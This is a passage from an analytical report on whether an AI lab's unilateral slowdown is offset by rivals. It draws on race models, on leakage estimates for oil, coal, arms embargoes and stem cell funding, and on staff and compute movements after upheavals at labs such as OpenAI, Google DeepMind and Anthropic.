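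Timing also matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research. The outcome depends on the hazard rate of racing, which is roughly the chance of disaster per unit of time:

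- Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β), the companies race, and they can't keep to a safe pace together.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*) × α, they may either race or stay level with safety research.
- Above (1 − *g*) × α, it no longer pays to race against a rival that always races, but staying level with safety research still works.

With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, if the rival never slows, a leader that slows down earns about 1.5% less than one that races. If the rival also slows once it has caught up, both do better than they would by racing. The companies, technology and danger are the same in both cases, so here the rivals' response depends on what each company expects the other to do.

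When the rival never slows in this model, the displacement rate is 0 because the rival was already going as fast as it could, but the most advanced AI still arrives on the rival's schedule. If two labs are level and doing much the same research, one can stop, halving the total amount of work, without delaying the frontier. The rivals claim can therefore be true in practice even at a low displacement rate. How much one lab's restraint delays dangerous AI depends on how far ahead that lab was.

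Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If companies hide new models until they deploy them, one can build a lead before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the danger is in the middle range, companies can keep to a safe pace only if the delay before rivals find out is short enough. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows, in a model where stopping is permanent, that both companies will stop by a certain point if each can immediately see when the other stops and they trust each other to act rationally. If detection is slow or trust is low, they may race until disaster strikes.

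Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capability increases the danger in a race where nobody can respond later. In the later models, a company can see whether a rival has slowed down and slow down in return. Labs could reveal how much computing power they use for research without revealing how good their unreleased AI models are.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a leading country and a lagging one, each choosing between a race and a moratorium on superintelligence. A racing country gives up some safety for a better chance of winning, but the gain shrinks as the outcome becomes more uncertain. For two equal countries that would otherwise each win half the time, racing while the other pauses raises a country's chance of winning to 73% when the uncertainty parameter is 0.15, but only to 54% when it is 1. Greater uncertainty therefore gives a country less reason to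 take advantage of its rival's pause.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share a fixed pool of resources, they spend more of it on speed. This suggests that if a lab closed and its rivals took over all its chips and staff, a larger fraction of the total would go to safety than before, and the rivals would not fully replace the lab's capability work. But the result depends on having fewer competitors, so it gives less reason to expect incomplete replacement when a lab slows down and stays in the race.

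### What would distinguish displacement from mutual slowing

The most direct evidence of how rivals respond when a lab slows down would be how much computing power they use for research afterward, compared with their earlier trend. Sales are a poor substitute, because rivals will gain customers whether or not they speed up. Release dates can also mislead, since a model released two months after the pause probably began training before it. Chip contracts and training runs that start after the pause are better signs.

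We would also want to know what happened to the chips. If the restrained lab returned them and its rivals rented them, compute was displaced, even if the rivals' total spending stayed on trend because they canceled other orders. If the lab used them to serve customers instead, any increase in rivals' research must have relied on chips they already had or got elsewhere.

Displacement is more likely if the lab that slows down led by a small margin, its rivals have spare computing power, and its customers can switch easily. Mutual slowing is more likely if rivals get much of their knowledge from that lab, can quickly see that it has slowed, and fear a disaster themselves. The number of labs and the share of rivals' spending committed under long contracts also affect how rivals respond.

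When rivals slow down after one lab does, they may all be responding to the same cause. If a lab pauses because its tests reveal a new danger, its rivals may run the same tests and pause too, and a chip shortage can slow everyone at once. A lab that loses time to a lawsuit or a quarrel among its leaders provides a cleaner test, because its rivals don't share the problem. But rivals may respond differently to an accidental delay than to a deliberate pause, because a deliberate pause could persuade them that the danger is real or that the lab would also honor an agreement.

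## Unilateral restraint in oil, coal, arms sales and stem cell research

For decades, governments have defended oil drilling, coal mining and arms exports by predicting that other suppliers would replace whatever they withheld. Economists have studied this prediction most closely for oil, where they call the share replaced "leakage."

### Oil

If Norway pumps one barrel less, the price of oil rises slightly, so other producers pump a little more and consumers use a little less. Leakage is the share of the missing barrel that other producers make up:

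leakage = supply elasticity / (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

This is the replacement-rate formula from labor economics, applied to barrels of oil instead of workers. *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions* (Prest, Fell and colleagues, 2023) derives it for oil and collects estimates of both elasticities. The nine supply estimates average 0.42 and the 21 demand estimates average 0.33, so leakage is 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.33), or 56%. The most extreme pairs of estimates give leakage of 32% and 82%. Alternatives to oil, such as electric cars, reduce leakage because they make demand more responsive to the price of oil.

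These figures come from a model because nobody can observe the response directly. If a well in New Mexico closes and a producer on another continent pumps half a barrel more as a result, nobody can distinguish that half barrel from the millions of others. The elasticities also describe responses over years, whereas oil producers can barely change their output over a few months.

Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues (2014), in *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country*, a working paper that *The Energy Journal* published in revised form in 2017, applied the same reasoning to Norway, which produces about 2% of the world's oil. They set both long-run elasticities at 0.5, which on its own would make leakage 50%. They then treated OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, as a single large producer that chooses its output to maximize its profit. For every ton of carbon dioxide in the oil that Norway leaves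 in the ground:

- other producers' extra oil adds back 0.55 tons
- people who switch from oil to coal and gas add 0.09 tons
- foreign producers emit 0.04 tons more while extracting the extra fuel
- Norway emits 0.03 tons less because it extracts less.

Global emissions therefore fall by about 0.35 tons, or 0.38 tons if OPEC members compete like other producers. Restraint loses almost two thirds of its direct effect, but Fæhn and colleagues conclude that Norway should make about two thirds of its contribution to global cuts by producing less oil. Relying only on lower Norwegian consumption would more than double the cost, partly because some aging fields earn so little that closing them costs little.

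Norway could avoid leakage by cutting production and consumption by the same amount. The production cut pushes the price up and the consumption cut pushes it down, so other producers and consumers have no reason to change what they do. *Partners, Not Rivals* makes this case for pursuing both policies together.

Oil producers also have a version of the "better me" argument, since some oil pollutes more than other oil. Prest and colleagues estimate that a barrel from Canada's oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of emissions over its whole life, compared with a world average of 520. When an oil sands producer closes, emissions fall by about 350 kilograms per barrel if the replacement oil comes from average producers, and by 280 if it comes from other oil sands producers.

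Closing a clean producer could in principle raise emissions if dirtier producers took over enough of its sales. If other producers replaced 56% of the lost oil (56% leakage), their oil would have to be about 1.8 times as polluting (1 / 0.56) to cancel out the cut. Oil rarely varies that much, and emissions fell in nearly 99% of the 1.53 million simulations that Prest and colleagues ran.

### Coal

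The US Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal land to mining companies, assumed a displacement rate of exactly 1 when it approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases covered about two billion tons of coal and would extend the lives of two mines that together produced 230 million tons a year, nearly a fifth of US output. Burning a year's output from the two mines releases about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. The bureau concluded that refusing the leases would make no appreciable difference to emissions, because power companies would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere.

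Two environmental groups sued. In *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the bureau's assumption that other mines would replace the coal "irrational" and contrary to basic principles of supply and demand. The bureau had offered no data on how much coal other mines could produce, how quickly or at what cost. It had also contradicted itself by stating that the replacement coal would be more expensive while denying that a higher price would reduce demand.

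One of the bureau's sources also undermined its position. In a 2008 government energy forecast, a scenario with coal prices 52% higher had 16% lower coal use in 2030, as power companies switched to gas, nuclear and renewable energy. Demand therefore fell about 0.3% for each 1% rise in price. Even if supply from other mines were ten times as responsive to price as demand, those mines would replace only 91% of the missing coal. The country would burn about 21 million tons less coal a year, avoiding about 35 million tons of carbon dioxide before counting emissions from the replacement fuels.

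On appeal, the state of Wyoming offered a better defense, arguing that other mines in the same basin would supply the replacement coal just as cheaply. If they had enough spare capacity, the price would hardly move and the displacement rate would be close to 1. The court did not decide whether Wyoming was right, because the bureau had never relied on that argument and had written only about mines outside the basin.

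US courts defer heavily to agencies, and the judges asked only whether the bureau had reasoned properly from evidence, so the ruling does not establish a displacement rate for coal. They ordered the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies had already begun mining under three of them.

A lab that defends its work by saying rivals would do it anyway is in the bureau's position, since it benefits from assuming full replacement, a rate of 1. The court's questions about which rivals would do the work, with what spare capacity and at what cost, also apply to the lab.

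### Arms sales

The future King Charles III allegedly defended his appearance at a Dubai arms fair by saying that if Britain didn't sell arms, someone else would. Philip Hammond, a former British foreign secretary, made a similar argument. In Justice Everywhere's *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, a philosopher calls this the inconsequence argument, because it treats the sales as making no morally relevant difference to the harm the buyers can do.

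The replaceability argument applies to arms sales only if another seller offers weapons that are about as good, in similar numbers, at a similar price and just as soon. That seller must also provide the training and spare parts that keep complex weapons working.

Arms embargoes are much harder to interpret than cuts in oil production because governments usually impose them on countries that are at war or preparing for one, and these countries want more weapons than before. If their imports stay level after an embargo, other suppliers may have filled the gap completely, or the embargo may have prevented a large increase.

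Individual cases suggest that other suppliers commonly replace simple weapons but are slow to replace advanced ones. In 1990 the United States cut off military sales to Pakistan over its nuclear program and withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. Pakistan turned to China, and the two countries jointly developed a modern equivalent, the JF-17, but it did not enter service until the late 2000s, well over a decade after the cutoff.

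South Africa had to replace its suppliers mostly by itself after the United Nations made an arms embargo mandatory in 1977. It built an arms industry whose artillery was good enough to export. But it could not make or openly buy modern fighters, and by the late 1980s its pilots in Angola were facing newer Soviet aircraft. If one country refuses to sell rifles or shells, another will often sell them, but a refusal to sell the most advanced weapons, which only a few countries make, can delay the buyer for years.

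### Stem cell research

In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal money to study cell lines that already existed, but not to create new ones or to study any created later. States, companies and donors could still fund any of this research.

*Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) estimated how much research Americans would have done without the funding limits by comparing the field with RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields took off after breakthroughs in the United States in 1998, but RNA interference had no special funding limits. Laboratories did not normally work on both, so stem cell scientists were unlikely to have moved into RNA interference. The economists counted the papers, from the United States and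 elsewhere, that cited each field's founding papers up to 2007.

American stem cell research was 35 to 40% below the expected level after the policy. The shortfall was about 59% in 2002 and 2003 and 29% from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 alone, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

Much of the recovery came from scientists who found ways around the limits. Researchers at the top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while those at other institutions did not. Harvard, for example, set up a stem cell institute that had raised about $50 million from donors by 2006, and kept its work physically separate from federally funded research. American scientists also worked with partners abroad, and after 2001 the limits had no detectable effect on papers with both American and foreign authors.

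These percentages measure American output relative to other countries' output, so an American decline and a foreign surge would look the same, and neither can be read as a displacement rate. Furman and colleagues found no statistically significant change in worldwide stem cell research relative to RNA interference, which is some evidence against a large surge abroad, but with only 16 founding stem cell papers, they could have missed a modest one.

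Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, concluded that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. Of the 1,847 papers they counted on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010, 34% had American contributors, the same share as for papers on RNA interference. The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because Vakili and colleagues also found an early lag. Researchers published only 42 papers on human embryonic stem cells in the five years after the 1998 breakthrough, so a total for the whole decade mostly reflects the later years, when American research had recovered.

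They attribute the recovery partly to state governments, which provided $250 million for this research in 2007. Publications rose quickly in the five states that began funding it in 2005 and 2006, including California and Massachusetts, and fell in states that never funded it. The five states may have been gaining anyway, since several were already strong in biology.

People in other countries saw an opportunity too. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described the field as a good one to enter because the United States and others were holding back. They also cite a study of the creation of new cell lines, the activity that the policy restricted most directly. The American share of that work fell, and between 2002 and 2005 the share of countries with permissive rules was 17.8% higher than their share of the field as a whole.

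Countries with stricter rules fared worse than the United States. Ten countries, including Germany, France and Japan, produced 11% of the papers on human embryonic stem cells but 28% of those on other stem cells. Most of them outlawed some or all research on human embryonic stem cells, so researchers there could not get around the limits by finding another funder. These shares don't measure how much of the missing work other countries did, though, because they add up to roughly 100% whether the total grows or shrinks.

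The United States used a similar tool in October 2014, when it paused new federal funding for certain gain-of-function experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017. The pause affected few projects, so a comparison of publication counts like the one for stem cells would have little statistical power.

### How frontier AI compares

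| Case | How alike the products are | Rivals' spare capacity | How fast rivals can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil | Nearly identical | Some in OPEC, and higher-cost fields elsewhere | Years for new fields |
| Powder River Basin coal | Similar, but other US coal costs more | Disputed in court | Not established |
| Arms | Alike for simple weapons, not for advanced ones | Only a few countries make advanced weapons | A decade or more for modern fighters |
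| Stem cell research | Similar, apart from access to particular cell lines | Few laboratories at first, more later | Three to six years |
| Frontier AI | Close for most customers, less so at the frontier | Short of chips, unless the lab gives up its own | Days for customers, months for models |

Most customers could switch from one leading model to another in days, so a lab that withdrew a product would probably lose its sales to rivals, much as Norway would if it cut oil production. A lab's most advanced model is more like a modern fighter jet, because rivals cannot supply the same capability until they catch up.

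When Norway stops pumping oil, other producers can't reach what it leaves under its territory. When an AI lab gives up chips, its rivals can rent them. The lab's researchers can also leave for those rivals, and they may want to if they disagree with the decision. Stem cell scientists mostly opposed the funding limits, and the best connected of them found other funding within a few years.

A lab can influence how much others offset its restraint. Fæhn and colleagues cite a 2012 result by the economist Bård Harstad that a group of countries can prevent leakage entirely by buying the foreign deposits that others would otherwise tap and leaving them unused. Similarly, a lab could hold on to its chips so that competitors can't use them. This is expensive, and a lab that has also given up revenue may not be able to afford it for long.

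Other leading labs already have staff, data centers and models in training, so they can respond sooner than Pakistan's new supplier did, though new data centers still take a long time to build. If the next two years matter most, slow displacement offsets less of a lab's restraint, just as slow replacement offsets less of one engineer's absence. American stem cell research, for example, had recovered by 2007, but the recovery did not restore the research missing from 2002.

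On these three measures, frontier AI probably has higher displacement than advanced arms. Its displacement may also be higher than oil's if the lab releases its chips and staff, and lower if it keeps them. This is a judgment from analogy, and the oil formula leaves out two effects that matter for AI. One lab's restraint can make rivals more afraid of the technology, and rivals can learn by copying a lab's latest models. Without these effects, the formula cannot produce a rate below 0, whereas some of the race models in the last section did because rivals in them feared a shared disaster.

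The 56% figure is still useful for testing a lab's claim that it does less harm by staying in the race than by leaving. If rivals would take on 56% of the lab's work, the claim holds only if each unit of that work would be at least about 1.8 times as dangerous in their hands. That might be true for a very careful lab. If rivals would take on only 20%, each unit would have to be at least five times as dangerous.

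## Where people, money and computing power went after upheavals at AI labs

Oil, coal, arms and stem cells can show only by analogy what happens to work that an AI lab stops doing. But AI labs have had their own upheavals, in which founders quit, a board fired a chief executive or a competitor hired away a team. Nobody arranged these to slow AI down, but they show where people, money and chips go when one lab suddenly has fewer of them.

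An upheaval can affect capability work across the field in three ways:

- It moves the work if people carry on elsewhere with about the same money and chips behind them.
- It adds to the work if the leavers attract investors and recruits that AI would not otherwise have had.
- It reduces the work if teams break up, projects lapse or people leave the field.

The same upheaval can slow the field's progress at first and speed it up later. Suppose ten researchers, who each produce ten units of progress a year, leave a lab to start their own. In the first year, the old lab makes up 50 of the missing 100 units by hiring people from outside AI. The founders produce only 30 while they raise money and wait for chips, so the field produces 20 fewer units than if they had stayed. By the third year, the old lab makes up 80 units and the founders are back to 100. Their investors also pay for ten more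 people from outside AI, who produce eight units each. The field then produces 160 more units a year than if the founders had stayed.

| Upheaval | Where the people went | Money and computing power | The lab they left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split at OpenAI, 2021 | Anthropic, a new lab | Billions from investors, chips from Google and Amazon | No clear delay |
| OpenAI board crisis, November 2023 | Almost everyone stayed | Microsoft offered to employ them all | One launch slipped by weeks |
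| OpenAI departures, 2024 | Two new labs and Anthropic | Billions for the new labs | Kept releasing models |
| Hire-and-license deals, 2024–25 | Microsoft, Amazon and Google | The buyers' own chips | Start-ups left the frontier or changed hands |
| Meta's hiring campaign, 2025 | Meta | Meta's own chips | OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer |
| Departures from Google, 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic and start-ups | Over $1 billion for one start-up | Already slow, near the front by November |
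| OpenAI's executive departures, 2026 | Meta, new ventures, many unknown | OpenAI raised half of what it sought in November | Staff nearly doubled |
| Anthropic's product staff, October 2026 | One to OpenAI, two unknown | None known | Too early to tell |

### Leavers who started new labs

In 2021 Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with Daniela Amodei and several colleagues to start Anthropic because they were uneasy about OpenAI's commercial direction, according to 霞光社's *硅谷AI大逃杀* (2026), a Chinese business column. Investors gave Anthropic $124 million that year. By late 2023 it had raised more than $7 billion and employed 300 people, up from 85 at the start of the year, as Pasricha reported in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. OpenAI grew from 375 to 770 people in the same year.

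凤凰网科技's *又一顶级华人研究员离职* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, puts Anthropic's staff at about 5,300 in September 2026 and OpenAI's at about 8,000 in October. Together, the two labs grew from about 460 people to more than 13,000 in under four years. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion, and raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market in November.

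Some of this capability work would have happened anyway. Some of Anthropic's recruits would otherwise have worked at OpenAI or Google, and during a chip shortage its chips would have gone partly to other developers. But a good part of the money would probably not have gone to capability work otherwise. Google and Amazon invested billions in Anthropic and supply the chips that, The Decoder reports, run its models. OpenAI bought its computing power from Microsoft at the time, so Google and Amazon could not easily have backed it instead. Google might have spent the money on its own models, but Amazon had no leading model to spend it on.

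The split also gave OpenAI a close rival, and in the race models, companies work hardest when they are close together. According to The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI*, the popularity of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has pushed OpenAI toward products it can sell soon and away from longer-term research.

The departures may have slowed OpenAI, since several of Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3, but the 33 months between GPT-3 and GPT-4 fit the earlier trend. GPT-2 came eight months after GPT-1, and GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, so each gap was about twice as long as the one before.

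Another group of senior staff left OpenAI in 2024. Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within months, when it had about ten employees, and another $2 billion in 2025. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion before it had a product. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic and later to Thinking Machines.

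Both new labs have struggled to keep their leaders. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines in July 2026, the fourth co-founder to go within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). She reportedly returned to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI systems to build better ones. Other Thinking Machines staff had gone back to OpenAI earlier in the year, and Palazzolo reported for The Information that several of the company's investors had no warning.

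People who returned to the lab they had left mostly lost time, having spent a year or two hiring, raising money and setting up computers. The investors' money did not go back with them. Thinking Machines could still spend its $2 billion on other researchers and chips, so a founder's return does not undo the increase in funding.

OpenAI probably lost something as well. The commenter gw claims that the company failed to scale up pretraining for about two years before early 2026. If so, the trouble began around the time of these departures. Nobody has shown that the departures caused it, and during the same period OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

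Three start-ups from 2026 show how easily well-known researchers can raise money. David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at DeepMind, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence at a valuation of $5.1 billion (Nolan, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, 2026). Recursive Superintelligence, founded by Richard Socher, formerly of the software company Salesforce, started with $650 million (SiliconANGLE, *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models*, 2026). In August, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three colleagues to found Discovery Loop. In their announcement, Jacobs and Dean say its first aim is to automate machine-learning research.

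Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Discovery Loop, and its venture fund GV co-led Recursive's funding round. These investments let Alphabet share in any profits from work that its own lab has lost. They also make leaving easier and suggest that Alphabet expects the founders to do something valuable that they would not have done inside Google.

These start-ups may never build a frontier model, and Anthropic is an unusually successful example. But people from other AI labs started three of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. Besides Anthropic, these are Mistral, started by former staff of DeepMind and Meta, and xAI, which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, started with researchers from several labs. Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines aren't among the nine.

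### Deals that hired a start-up's staff

Large companies have also taken over small labs without buying them. In a hire-and-license deal, the large company pays to use a start-up's technology and hires its founders and many of its staff. The start-up passes much of the payment to its investors and survives as a smaller company. The arrangement is quicker than an acquisition and may attract less scrutiny from competition regulators, although Britain's regulator examined the Inflection deal as a merger before clearing it.

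| Start-up | Date | Who hired the staff | Reported payment | What the start-up did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | March 2024 | Microsoft | $650 million | Turned to software for businesses |
| Adept | June 2024 | Amazon | About $330 million | Carried on with a much smaller team |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | Google | $2.7 billion | Stopped training its own large models |
| Windsurf | July 2025 | Google | $2.4 billion | Another start-up, Cognition, bought what was left |

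Unlike a split, which adds a competitor, these deals reduce the number of competitors. Having fewer labs did not necessarily slow the field, because Inflection, Adept and Character.AI were finding it hard to pay for enough computing power, and their researchers moved to companies that had it.

Teams still took time to release products after moving. Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, the first large model from its new team, about 17 months after it hired Inflection's staff. Google released a coding product from the team it took on from Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, within about four months. Teams that build on existing models can start again faster than teams that train models from scratch, which have to wait for chips, data and a finished training run.

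Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021, frustrated that it would not release the chatbot he had helped to build, and co-founded Character.AI. Google brought him back through a deal in 2024 and made him a co-leader of its Gemini models. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years after the deal (Reuters, *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI*, 2026).

The same month, the chipmaker Nvidia hired the team of another start-up, Essential AI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) treats the hire as ordinary consolidation among start-ups, unlike Shazeer's move between two leading labs. The distinction matters because a researcher who leaves a start-up short of chips gives up much less than one who leaves Google.

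### Microsoft's offer to OpenAI's staff

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Greg Brockman, its president, quit within hours (Giles, 2023, *The exodus from OpenAI grows after CEO Sam Altman is pushed out*), and three senior researchers resigned the same night. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, announced three days later that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group. It also offered to hire anyone who followed them at the same pay.

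After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to him and OpenAI's staff. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days, most of the board left, and almost no employees moved to Microsoft.

If the staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have had more than 90% of OpenAI's people, the data centers they already used and a license to much of their technology. The work would have stopped for weeks or months while they rebuilt the rest, then continued under another name. In terms of the displacement rate, a rival was ready to take on nearly all the work of a lab that had just lost its leader. The board could legally dismiss the chief executive, but it could not keep the researchers or the chips.

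A threat to leave is weaker evidence than an actual move, however. The employees gave up little by signing a letter, and they had a financial reason to want Altman back, because investors were about to buy their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Some would probably have stayed or gone to other labs. Microsoft was also a special case, since it was already OpenAI's investor and supplier. If the leaders of Anthropic or Google DeepMind fell out, no other company would have the same license and hardware ready.

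The crisis delayed OpenAI a little, postponing its store for customized chatbots from late November 2023 to January 2024. The longer-term harm came from people losing trust in each other. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman, and Murati had briefly replaced him. By August 2024 only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained, according to Fortune (2024), and Sutskever, Murati and Schulman had all left by the end of September.

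### Moves between established labs

In 2025 Meta tried to build a leading lab by hiring from the others. It paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new unit called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made personal offers to researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Apple, according to OODA Loop. Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to match the offers because that would be unfair to equally good engineers whom Meta had not approached.

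Shengjia Zhao, who helped build ChatGPT and GPT-4, became the unit's chief scientist, and The Next Web counts about seven other researchers who also left OpenAI for Meta. OpenAI still released GPT-5 in August. Axios reports that several of Meta's recruits soon left, some for OpenAI.

A move like this can increase total research even if no money or people enter the field. If Meta had twice as much research compute per person as the old lab, then with the earlier weight of 0.45 on computing power, a researcher would contribute about 1.37 (2^0.45) times as much research effort there as at the old lab. Researchers tend to move to labs with more computing power because access to it is one of the things they look for in a job.

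That extra effort may not advance the frontier, though. A researcher who leaves the leading lab for one a year behind will spend part of the time repeating what the leader has already done. As a result, the most advanced model might arrive slightly later, and the gap between the leader and its followers might narrow. Someone worried about frontier AI could see the move as a small gain, but a smaller gap may also make the labs race harder.

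Google had the most public losses of 2026. In June, Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper left for Anthropic within days of each other. Jumper had shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic, so part of the team stayed together.

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 5% after the news, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet's efforts* (Kahn, 2026). Stock markets were falling worldwide at the time, so the drop is a poor measure of how much investors valued the two researchers.

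Google's slowdown began before the departures and may have helped to cause them. Kahn points out that Google was taking about four months to replace its best widely available model, while Anthropic had released two large updates and a new class of model in the same period. Current and former employees blamed the slowdown on bureaucracy and a fear of taking risks.

By November Google was close to the front. Its Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 62, according to 凤凰网科技. The loss of one of Gemini's leaders caused no visible delay, but five months is too short for a full test because a model released in November relies on work done before June.

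After people leave a weakened lab, its computing power can also go to a competitor. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two co-founders of Musk's lab xAI, left in February 2026 (Tech Brew, 2026). Anthropic hired one of xAI's co-founders that year, according to CRN's *Anthropic's 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* (2026). Anthropic also pays SpaceX, which now owns xAI, about $15 billion a year for computing power, 霞光社 reports.

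The deal is an example of a lab's parent company renting hardware to a direct competitor. The departures may have had nothing to do with it, and SpaceX may have had chips to spare anyway.

### OpenAI's executives and Anthropic's product staff

OpenAI lost far more senior people in 2026 than Google did. Business Insider counted 12 OpenAI executives who left or stepped back in the first eight months, according to 凤凰网科技. Their areas included operations, sales, video generation, science, hardware and safety. Three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's program to build data centers, went to Meta, according to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026).

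Some of these exits followed decisions to cut or reorganize projects. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, which cost about $1 million a day to run. It also split up its science group and moved the work into other teams. The people who had led this work left, and the computing power they had used became available for ChatGPT and coding tools. The changes reduced work on video and probably increased work on the company's main models.

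Insiders disagree about how much OpenAI lost. One source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders (*OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). The Next Web describes a company losing the people who were drawn to its mission. Each account could be true of different people. Executives also matter less to the next model than the researchers who train it.

OpenAI's staff grew from about 4,500 in March to about 8,000 in October, but most of the new employees work in sales, delivery and services for business customers, so the growth doesn't show whether the company replaced the researchers it lost. Early testers disliked GPT-6.2 even though it ranked second on the Artificial Analysis index. In November, the month of Anthropic's record listing, OpenAI raised $15 billion, half of what it had sought. Investors had many reasons to prefer Anthropic, chiefly its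 revenue, and the departures from OpenAI may have been a minor one.

The safety losses are easier to interpret. OpenAI's head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams all left within a few weeks, and 霞光社 reports that the company also disbanded the separate team that prepared for severe risks. Rivals are less likely to take over a lab's safety work than its products, so an upheaval can reduce the field's safety work while leaving capability work largely unchanged.

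Anthropic also lost staff just before its stock market listing. The product manager Cat Wu, the engineer Thariq Shihipar and Anthony Morris, who created the desktop version of Claude Code, all left within a week in October. According to TMTPost's Chinese report *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, Wu joined OpenAI to manage its core products. Neither Shihipar, who planned to rest, nor Morris announced a move to a rival.

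The rivals claim predicts moves like Wu's. OpenAI was already building similar tools, and it gained someone who knew how the most successful one had developed. But in July 2025 Wu and Boris Cherny, who invented Claude Code, had left Anthropic for the coding start-up Cursor and returned two weeks later. A report written during those two weeks would have recorded a serious loss for Anthropic that was soon reversed.

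### What the workforce data add

Nolan reports results from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies in August 2026. Google DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left, down from about twelve in 2023. In 2025, Meta hired 3 people for each one who left, OpenAI hired 5.7 and Anthropic hired 22.

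All four labs were gaining more people than they lost. Moves between them cannot explain this, because each move counts as one arrival and one departure. Most of their growth must have come from outside the group, such as from universities, new graduates and other technology companies. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, for example. When a researcher leaves for a rival, someone new to frontier AI usually fills the last vacancy in the resulting chain.

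Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% moved to another leading lab. Some of the other 40% do capability work at start-ups such as Ineffable Intelligence. If Zeki's records are complete, fewer than 40% therefore gave up capability work.

DeepMind probably ended the year with more specialists in large language models than it started with, although Nolan also reports a net loss of expertise in the field. He bases this on percentages, as 19.2% of the people who left were specialists, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. But two people joined for each one who left, so DeepMind gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost. The newcomers may be less experienced than Shazeer.

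Even DeepMind, the lab with the worst ratio, has grown fast. Its research and engineering staff grew by 27% a year from 2022, compared with 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. At 27% a year, staff numbers double in just under three years. A departure from a lab growing this quickly slows its expansion but hardly ever makes it smaller.

Older figures show how common ordinary departures are. The venture capital firm SignalFire measured the share of people hired between 2021 and early 2023 who were still at the same company two years later. It was 80% at Anthropic, 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. If people left at a steady rate, annual losses were about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20%, respectively.

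SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. These ratios do not show how many people moved. Eight people moving one way and one moving the other would give the same ratio as 800 and 100. SignalFire expected part of the imbalance, because Anthropic was new and fashionable while DeepMind had many long-serving staff.

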